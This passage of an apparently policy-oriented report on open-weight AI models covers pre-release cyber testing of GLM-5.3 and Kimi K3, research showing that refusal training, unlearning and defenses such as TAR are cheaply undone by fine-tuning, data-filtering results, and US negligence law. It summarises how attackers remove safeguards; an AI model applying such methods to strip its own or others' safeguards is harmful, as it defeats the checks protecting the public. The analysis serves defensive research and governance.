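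Z.AI also seems to have been surprised. It wrote in its model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, although Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Both can be true if Z.AI wanted a model that could find flaws and ended up with one that could also exploit them. A forecast of the model's cyber capability based on GLM-5.2, the obvious proxy, would have been much too low.

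The delay gave defenders some time, though eleven days or two weeks is short for patching widely used software. Z.AI said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also began offering scans to open-source maintainers. Z.AI acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. By September 6, its Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads in the previous month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. The small number of fine-tuned versions fits the view that few people can retrain a model with 753 billion parameters, though the count excludes versions that weren't uploaded.

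Z.AI also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters. Before the release, people used it on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who had made it. A developer can learn a lot about ordinary use from an anonymous trial, but the trial is of little use as a safety stage, because outside testers can't compare the model with its developer's claims.

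Tse and colleagues' framework calls for adversarial fine-tuning tests before open release. It cites a document dated September 14, so it came out after the GLM-5.3 weights and can't have governed their release. Z.AI's next frontier model will be the first real indication of whether the company follows it.

### What the government institutes tested

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. Moonshot released K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026. UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, and Anzen Research, which audited the model independently, dates the release of the weights to July 27. Because the assessment came out four days before the weights, it could in principle have changed the decision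 to release them.

K3 was clearly weaker at hacking than the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, higher than GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this means K3 can sometimes break into small, poorly protected systems if somebody gives it a way in.

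The institutes reported on K3 as Moonshot served it and didn't describe a modified version. For the American hosted models, they turned off the outer safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide capability. This was hardly necessary for K3 in cybersecurity, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The results are therefore a reasonable estimate of what someone could do by downloading K3 and using it unaltered. They don't measure what further training would add, which can be a lot, as with GLM-5.3.

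Testing through a host can also make a model look safer than its weights are, because the provider may apply its own filters. Anzen Research found that some of its results on K3's refusals and knowledge partly reflected the behavior of the company serving the model.

K3 also changed the comparison that Thinking Machines relied on. Its weights came out between those of Inkling and Inkling-Small, so the best open model available for comparison became noticeably better at hacking within fifteen days. If a rule allows any release that adds little to existing open models, it becomes easier to satisfy whenever another developer publishes a stronger one, so it mainly constrains the developer in the lead. Z.AI couldn't have used this rule to justify releasing GLM-5.3, which beat K3 on ExploitBench by more than 20 points in Z.AI's own tests.

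For earlier models, the institutes' results came after release. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, about three weeks after the weights came out. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models but might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. CAISI tested only prompt-based jailbreaks and added that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) describes CAISI's evaluation of that model as a comparison of capabilities in fields from hacking to mathematics.

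UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks and said it would test Kimi K3 the same way once the weights were public. According to The Decoder, the institute cautioned that its results may slightly underestimate open models because it hadn't tuned them for the tests. Better prompts and tools may improve the results only slightly, but GLM-5.3 suggests that retraining could improve them more.

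Hadley's pilot, published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, included modified models, but other people had modified them, and the pilot measured whether models complied with requests, not how capable they were.

### "Not reported" and "not done"

| Model | Weights public | Worst-case fine-tuning test | Who reported it | Stated release rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Reported | OpenAI | Holistic judgment, with unpublished thresholds |
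| Inkling | July 15, 2026 | Reported | Thinking Machines | The most open option the evidence supports |
| Inkling-Small | July 30, 2026 | Reported | Thinking Machines | Same as Inkling |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | Developer's reports unchecked | UK AISI and CAISI tested the unmodified model | Unchecked |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | Not reported in the model card | Nobody | Weights follow safety evaluations and limited access |

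The table leaves out DeepSeek V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Mistral Large 4. Their developers' own reports have not been checked for this kind of testing, so the models' absence from the table doesn't show whether it was done.

A developer that reports no test may still have run one. It might have kept quiet on legal advice or to avoid helping attackers, or published the test somewhere other than the model card. But a hosting platform or a hospital deciding whether to use the model can't rely on a test that nobody has described, and a regulator would have to ask for it. Silence also hurts other developers. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

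Company frameworks don't always show whether a developer has tested this way. Tse and colleagues cite the second version of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped. That is a good reason to test more thoroughly before release, but the citation doesn't establish what Meta requires of itself before it publishes weights.

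A standard form would make it easier to interpret what developers leave out of their reports. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "Safety Card" with a section on the risks of open weights, including how much effort it would take to bypass the model's safeguards. The card also covers whether the developer evaluated safety again after training on synthetic data, and whether it assessed the influence of the model that produced the data. Those questions would apply to Inkling, whose final training phase used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios.

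If every developer filled in such a card, readers could at least see when one left "effort required to bypass safety" blank. However, the proposal makes quantitative safety evidence optional, so a developer could complete the card by describing its safeguards in words, without publishing a score for a modified model.

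## Do any safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Bypassing the safeguards on most open models takes a few hours of work and a small computing bill. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights. Researchers often measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of examples. Researchers who propose defenses often report that they withstand thousands of harmful examples or more. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best of these defenses fail within several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

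Pretraining data filtering has lasted much longer, up to about 10,000 fine-tuning steps in the best-known experiment. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues call it the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data could undo the filtering in that experiment for less than $100.

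### Why refusal training is shallow

Refusal training changes little of what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more fine-tuning on a related task brings the hidden capability back.

An attacker therefore only has to get the model answering again, which is why 51 examples were enough for Dombrowski and colleagues.

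A developer can try to make safeguards harder to remove, or try to take dangerous knowledge out of the finished model. It can also keep the model from learning that knowledge, but it has to decide to do so before pretraining begins.

### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known attempt to harden a finished model. The developer rehearses the attack during training:

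1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for a limited number of steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much progress the attack made.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would make less progress, while also training it to stay useful on harmless tasks.
4. Repeat with new simulated attacks.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the general form of such defenses as

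L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

θ stands for the weights the developer will release and θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack. L_align is the usual training objective, which rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and doing well on ordinary ones. R is a penalty that grows when the simulated attack works, and λ sets how much that penalty counts relative to everything else. Training minimizes the total, so it favors weights from which harmful fine-tuning progresses slowly.

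The formula also shows the limits of the protection. θ′ is the result of one kind of attack of one length, so if the developer simulates attacks of 100 steps, the formula doesn't penalize what happens at step 1,000.

Some related defenses let an attacker remove a model's refusals but make the resulting model useless. In a method called CTRAP, the developer simulates a harmful training step and then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. An attacker who later fine-tunes the released model should end up with one that no longer refuses but can't hold a conversation either, so it would be no help with a weapon. The defense works only if the model does collapse and the attacker can't repair it.

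### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. One of them, RMU, changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The developer trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations resembling random noise, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. Circuit breaking is similar, but pushes the activations for hazardous text in a direction unrelated to the original one. If these methods worked as intended, an attacker would have to teach the model the subject again from the beginning.

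The versions of Llama that Che and colleagues tested mostly recovered their knowledge after a handful of fine-tuning steps, so they must still have contained much of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same pattern in models they had trained themselves. Immediately after unlearning, their RMU model was much worse at medical text than models trained on data with the medical material filtered out. When they fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the RMU model recovered almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. A developer that compared the models only at release would have wrongly judged the RMU model safer.

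Harmless fine-tuning can undo unlearning as well as weaken refusals. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working.

### Testing the defenses independently

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues retested TAR and RepNoise, a defense that pushes activations on harmful text toward noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, small changes to the attack were enough to overturn the original conclusions. These included changes to the fine-tuning data, prompt format, training software, and random seed, which determines the chance elements of a training run.

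The random seed is the most telling of these, because changing it requires no skill. An attacker can run the same attack ten times and keep the best result, so a defense that holds in nine of those runs has failed, even though its average score would look excellent.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) designed *TamperBench* to replace these one-off comparisons with a common test. They tampered in nine ways with each of 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defenses built in. Two of the attacks used harmless fine-tuning, six used harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal calculations while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging.

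They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates each reply from 0 to 1 by how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition excludes attacks that leave a model much less useful. Without it, one Qwen model reached a high harmfulness score while its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

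Under the worst attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. Some of these high scores are only partly due to tampering, because a few models had little safety training to lose. Mistral's instruction-tuned model, for example, scored 0.64 before any tampering.

The defended models did little better. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the largest improvement of the five. But even before any attack, the TAR model answered about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, against about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from the model ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few developers would release a model whose score had dropped that much.

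Hossain and colleagues tested seven defenses on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The defenses did better when the researchers limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. Under that weak attack, a tuned version of a defense called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defenses could help a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, where it can inspect the data and cap the training, but nobody can impose those limits on a person who has downloaded the weights.

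Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but size alone did not protect two larger ones. In a smaller set of runs, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 harmful examples, and the models reached 0.86 and 0.93, respectively.

### Letting the attack run longer

Zloczower and colleagues point out that developers have to commit to a defense before release, while attackers can examine the released model and then decide how long to train. They surveyed 15 defenses and concluded that all of them protect against a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes or trains briefly.

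To test this, they applied six of the defenses to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model with three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples and repeated the attack at three learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each step), for 72 runs in total. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, but the smallest was only 0.022, so "all 72" covers both complete failures and defenses that barely moved. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. Other cases at that learning rate were less uniform:

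| Defense and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 (0.013 at release) | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 (0.028 at release) | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine on Llama 2 had the worst outcome for a developer, because the attacked model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP was meant to make the attacked model collapse, but the model lost only about an eighth of its general ability. VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success, though the defended model started with lower general ability than the undefended Zephyr (0.425 versus 0.664).

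Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed, and their attacker trained repeatedly on the same examples instead of collecting more. A real attacker could try more seeds and collect more examples, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not last either. They didn't test TAR, so *TamperBench* is the better evidence on that method. The two studies give little reason to expect that any published defense added after pretraining will stop a persistent attacker who has the weights.

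### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, a team from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried keeping the knowledge out from the start. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats. Their filter worked in stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects close to biological weapons.
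2. A program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few to matter and went straight through.
3. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, judged the rest.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. This could remove harmless documents, such as an article on hospital hygiene that contained "pathogen" and one other listed word. The researchers trained the filtered models on as much text as the unfiltered one, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so that any difference between them would come from the content.

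O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Dombrowski and colleagues also used. On the public version of its biology section, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the smallest Llama model's 55% in the safety-gap study is weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

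The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on biology papers from the WMDP collection for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than any earlier study they compared themselves with. The filtered models resisted this training over ten times longer than models protected by circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. Both descriptions are consistent with the models relearning slowly.

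Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had undone circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This may be the study's most useful finding for a hospital or a small company, since someone who fine-tunes a filtered model for a harmless purpose is unlikely to reintroduce that knowledge.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But they were research models that had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A small loss of ability in chemistry or medicine could matter more in a model people rely on for work.

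O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, reasoning that a confidently wrong model would be even harder to correct. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the last phase of training. This often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even wrong text made them more familiar with the subject.

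### Supplying the missing information

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone pastes it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. A model that can search the web may be able to find such material on its own, and anyone who downloads open weights can connect the model to a search tool.

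Models trained with circuit breaking failed to answer even when given the passage, so the method complemented filtering. But no model the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied text.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the search. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool doesn't need the model to find it. But finding the paper is often the easy part. A model that understands the field might be better than an ignorant one at recognizing which of forty papers matters and why its protocol fails. Human experts search more effectively than novices, and Casper and colleagues expect the same of models, but they knew of no direct test on large ones. Until someone runs that test, a developer that filters its training data can't say how much protection remains once the model has a browser, as gpt-oss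 did in OpenAI's tests.

### What the attack costs

The four fine-tuning attacks on each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. From that, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attack takes about ten chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can run a few thousand more for little extra money.

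They expect data to be the larger obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and these are deliberately harmless stand-ins. Someone who wanted dangerous training material would have to find experts willing to write or select it. This is plausible, but if a state laboratory or a careless research group put together a good collection and it leaked, everyone after that would pay only for the computing.

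Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering worked, especially on larger models. Between the smallest model and the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

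The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, which come from a public database. At the rates they assume, recovering the lost performance in predicting viral sequences cost about $1 for the model with 150 million parameters, about $15 at 650 million, and $47 to $79 at 3 billion. Even the largest of these sums is trivial, especially next to the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for its attacker.

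Training on permitted data also restored some of the missing ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. This makes the Wikipedia result less reassuring, because a company that adapts a model to a related subject may restore more of the missing ability than one that trains it on unrelated text.

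### Filtering at larger scale

Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford studied whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These are smaller than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so their evidence about scale is a trend across sizes, not a test on a large model.

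They also filtered individual tokens. A web page on sailing might include two sentences about treating an infected wound, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page. A token filter can replace just those two sentences with a placeholder, so the model can still learn from the rest of the page.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size. The token-filtered model was also slightly weaker in general biology, the subject closest to medicine.

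Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models back to normal medical performance. At the largest size, a token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as an unlearned one, but a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering was also the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, where it was over ten times more durable than circuit breaking. The two experiments used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods.

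The two later studies also differ on how the fine-tuning needed for an attack changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with size in protein models when they measured how well the models predicted viral sequences. A falling share can still mean more fine-tuning in total. If the share halves while pretraining grows tenfold, the attack needs five times as much fine-tuning. The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, so any forecast for frontier models extrapolates the trend across a hundredfold difference in size.

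In the one case near that scale, OpenAI filtered some biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found the filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a lot, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so comparisons are difficult. A developer also may not discover that its filter missed something until a long training run ends.

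A model trained on data with a subject filtered out might be bad at recognizing that subject, and so bad at refusing questions about it. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model had this problem: after refusal training, it turned down ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. To their surprise, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. It could tell medicine from everything else but was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train it to discuss one and decline the other.

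### A removable module

Filtering leaves the developer without a capable version for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need the virology that the developer removed. Some researchers have therefore tried to confine the hazardous knowledge to one part of the model. During pretraining, the developer lets text on the hazardous subject change only a small, designated subset of the weights. It can then delete those weights from the public release and keep the full model on its own servers for vetted customers.

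Cloud and colleagues proposed a form of this called gradient routing in 2024, and Roland and colleagues published a version called modular pretraining in July 2026. Rathi and Radford describe one possible advantage over filtering. A filter leaves in any virology text that its labels miss, but a model that has begun to store virology in one place might, in principle, also store what it learns from unlabeled virology text there.

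Like filtering, withholding a module should be durable because the remaining weights should never have learned the subject. It should therefore have similar weaknesses. An attacker with the right data could train the knowledge back in, and a user could paste it into the prompt. The withheld module would also be worth stealing, because a thief could use it to restore the full model without any fine-tuning.

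### Why hacking is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, and fails for general tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic language found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate, which is consistent with this explanation because a model can be rude without knowing any particular fact. Hacking depends partly on precise knowledge, such as how a particular attack tool works. Much of the rest is a general ability to read unfamiliar code, notice what its author overlooked, and keep trying until something breaks, which programmers also use to fix bugs.

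A developer could filter out malware source code, instructions for specific attacks and published exploits. This might make the model slower and less reliable at the tasks those documents cover. It would also remove material that defenders study, and the model could still program unless the developer gave up its coding ability too. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open question for filtering, and none of the filtering experiments described above measured hacking.

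Filtering pretraining data would probably not be enough to prevent hacking either, since Z.AI says GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came entirely from post-training. Attackers can also supply missing information during use more easily in hacking than in biology. They can give the model the target's source code or a newly published security fix, even if it learned nothing about that flaw in training. Filtering may still be worth doing for narrow topics, but there is no published evidence that it would keep a strong coding model from hacking.

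### What a developer can truthfully claim

As of late 2026, no developer can truthfully say that its open model will keep refusing harmful requests after someone modifies it. A developer can say that the released version refuses them, which is useful to people who run it unaltered, as long as it doesn't present this as protection against people who change the model.

A developer that filtered its pretraining data can claim more. It can say that the released model does poorly on a named test of hazardous knowledge, if it has ruled out shortcuts such as picking the longest answer, and that fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, if it checked. It can also say how much hostile training the model withstood, as long as it gives the conditions. An honest version might read: "We fine-tuned the model on 300 million tokens of virology papers. It closed half the gap with an unfiltered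 model after 2,000 steps and nearly all of it after 9,000. The computing cost $60, not including the cost of the data." These figures are invented, but readers could compare figures like these across developers, which they can't do with a phrase like "robust to tampering."

Such a statement gives an upper limit on the price of an attack. An attacker might find a cheaper method, but the developer has shown that $60 is enough. For the same reason, the developer should report the most successful of many attacks, continue training past the point where the defense seems to hold, and publish the model's general ability alongside its harmfulness. It should also run the same attack on an undefended version to measure how much of the delay came from the defense.

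The developer should report how the model performs when someone gives it the missing information, and whether it tested the model with a search tool. For hacking, the developer can claim little beyond what a worst-case fine-tuning test measures, which is the model's ability after its refusals are removed and it is trained further.

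## Is worst-case testing a reasonable standard of care?

Developers of open weights know that strangers will remove the safeguards, and they have no reliable way to prevent it. A court deciding whether a developer was careless would therefore look closely at what the developer did before release. In the United States, such a case would mostly fall under tort law, which lets people recover money from those who wrongfully harmed them and varies by state. Courts have not settled how tort law applies to modified open models, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about factory machines, farm equipment and guns.

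### The parts of a negligence claim

Suppose a criminal downloads a model, removes its refusals, trains it further on hacking and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies, and her family sues the original developer for negligence. The family would have to prove three things besides the death itself:

- Duty: the developer owed some care to people like the patient, even though it had no dealings with them.
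- Breach: it took less care than a prudent developer would have taken.
- Causation: more care would have prevented the death, and the link between the two is close enough to justify liability.

Foreseeability matters at each step, because courts don't hold people liable for dangers that nobody could have expected. The family could easily show that the developer should have expected someone to remove the refusals, since Hugging Face lists thousands of models without them. Duty and causation would be harder to prove.

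Judges often explain breach with a formula from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that an owner is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution prevents only some of the harm, P should be the amount by which it lowers the probability. Juries rarely see actual numbers, but the formula clarifies what the two sides are arguing about.

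Suppose a developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test for $2 million and, by acting on the result, avert a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $50 billion harm. Averting that chance is worth $5 million, so a prudent developer would run the test. Now suppose withholding the weights would cost the public $500 million in lost benefits. Reasonable care would require withholding them only if the chance of harm exceeded 1%, because 1% of $50 billion is $500 million.

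The same sum gives a break-even point for each precaution. These figures are also hypothetical:

| Precaution | Burden | Due if it averts a chance greater than |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the refusals and retest | $20,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Full worst-case fine-tuning test | $2 million | 1 in 25,000 |
| Withhold the weights | $500 million | 1 in 100 |

Between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 100, a developer would have to test its model but could still publish it.

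The $5 million figure holds only if the developer acts on a bad result, which also costs money. Suppose a test of 1,000 similar models would find 999 of them harmless and one with a 10% chance of causing the harm. Without the test, each model appears to have a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing it, and withholding any of them looks unjustified. Testing lets the developer withhold the dangerous one, which averts an expected loss of $5 billion at a cost of $500 million. That cost averages $500,000 per model, so testing and withholding together cost $2.5 million per model, half of the $5 million expected loss they avert.

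A less precise test might flag 100 of the 1,000 models, each with a 0.1% chance of causing the harm. The total risk is the same, but 0.1% is too low to justify withholding any of them. The developer would have spent $2 million per model without changing any release, though it might still learn enough to warn people. A test is therefore worth its cost mainly if it distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

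A defendant would also point out that few developers run such tests. Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932, in a case about barges lost in a storm. The tugs towing them had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. He held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

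### What weakens the sum

Nobody knows P, because open models haven't caused enough catastrophes for anyone to calculate a rate. Both sides would rely on expert opinion. If the family's expert put the chance at 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would be $10 million, and reasonable care would clearly require the $2 million test. If the developer's expert put it at 1 in a million, the expected loss would be $50,000, and the test would be a waste of money. A worst-case test improves the estimate of what the model can do, but not of how many people will try to misuse it.

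The loss, L, can exceed everything the developer owns. A company with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than $1 billion, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of a ruinous lawsuit costs it $100,000 in expectation, far less than the test. Under the legal standard, the full $50 billion loss still counts, but the threat of a lawsuit gives the company little reason to meet that standard. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse, and that developers be required to carry insurance. Both measures would give a company a financial reason to prevent losses it could never cover.

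The attacker might have done the same harm with another model. If there is a 60% chance of that, the test averts only $2 million of expected harm and the developer breaks even. Above 60%, the test isn't worth running. This is the marginal-risk argument used as a legal defense. It has some force, but a developer can't honestly use it without knowing how its model compares with its rivals' once the refusals are removed. And if every developer relied on this defense, none of them would test.

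The family would also have to prove which model the attacker used. A hosted service keeps logs, but a copy running on the attacker's own computer may leave nothing for investigators to find.

### Machines with their guards removed

Courts have dealt for decades with manufacturers whose customers disabled a safety device. The leading New York decision is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980), from the state's Court of Appeals. Gerald Robinson, who was 17, had worked for about three weeks at a factory that molded plastic beads onto nylon cord. Reed-Prentice had built the molding machine with a gate that covered the moving parts and had to be closed for the machine to run. The factory couldn't thread its cord through a closed gate, so it cut a hole about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. Robinson's hand went through the hole and into the mold.

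A jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice, but the court dismissed the case. It held that a manufacturer must sell a machine that is safe at the time of sale, but isn't responsible if someone later destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been." Reed-Prentice knew the factory was modifying its machines. Its representatives had visited and seen two identical machines with holes in their gates, and the company had written to complain.

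Judge Fuchsberg dissented, and his reasoning resembles the Hand formula. An expert had testified that controls that kept both of the operator's hands busy, costing $200, or a vertical gate, costing $400 to $500, could make the $28,000 machine safe for beadwork. Fuchsberg thought a jury could find the maker careless for omitting a $200 fix when it knew the injury was likely, and he compared the sale to handing a loaded gun to a child.

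The majority's rule would favor developers of open-weight models. Refusal training would correspond to the gate, and the person who trained it away would bear the blame. The court also said that a manufacturer needn't design a product that is impossible to abuse. But the comparison is imperfect, because Reed-Prentice's gate made the accident impossible unless someone altered it, whereas people can get past a model's refusals with clever prompts alone. If the family could show that the criminal needed only prompts, the developer couldn't blame a modification.

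The rule is also weaker if the safety feature was badly designed, as was alleged in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (New York Court of Appeals, 2014). A farmer owned a tractor-driven post hole digger with a plastic shield over part of its spinning driveline. The shield kept hitting the ground and eventually broke, so he threw it away and didn't buy a $40 replacement. A 16-year-old girl helping to steady the machine lost an arm when her jacket caught in the driveline.

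The manufacturer's engineers had tested the machine in the field, and one testified that the shield sometimes touched the ground. Nobody had tested what repeated contact would do to it. The shield's maker had hit a frozen shield once with a weight and, in another test, pushed against it with a load of 270 pounds. A jury awarded about $8.8 million and put 35% of the fault on the distributor, 30% on the manufacturer and 30% on the farmer, with the rest divided between the girl's stepfather and the dealer. The court upheld the verdict. The farmer hadn't tried to defeat the shield, and there was evidence that it had failed under foreseeable use.

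A model's refusals can fail in the same way. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its medical notes can unintentionally undo much of the refusal training. A developer that expects customers to fine-tune its model but never checks how this affects the refusals is much like the engineers who never tested the shield against the ground. The decision wouldn't help the family of the patient killed by a hacker, though, because the New York Court of Appeals repeated that a manufacturer isn't responsible when someone deliberately destroys a key safety feature, no matter how foreseeable that is.

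### Warnings

A developer that isn't liable for a model's design could still be liable for failing to warn. Luis Liriano, also 17, had worked at a supermarket for a week when a meat grinder caught his hand. The manufacturer, Hobart, had sold the grinder with a guard, but someone removed it while the supermarket owned the machine, and nothing on the machine warned against using it without one. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a failure-to-warn claim can survive even where *Robinson* bars a design claim.

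The case then returned to the Second Circuit, the federal court that had asked the question. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), it upheld the verdict against Hobart, though the jury had assigned Hobart only 5% of the liability and the employer 95%. A second jury assigned Liriano a third of the fault. Hobart argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. Judge Calabresi answered that a warning can also tell people about a safer option. Drivers can see that a road is steep, but they may not know about a flatter detour unless a sign mentions it.

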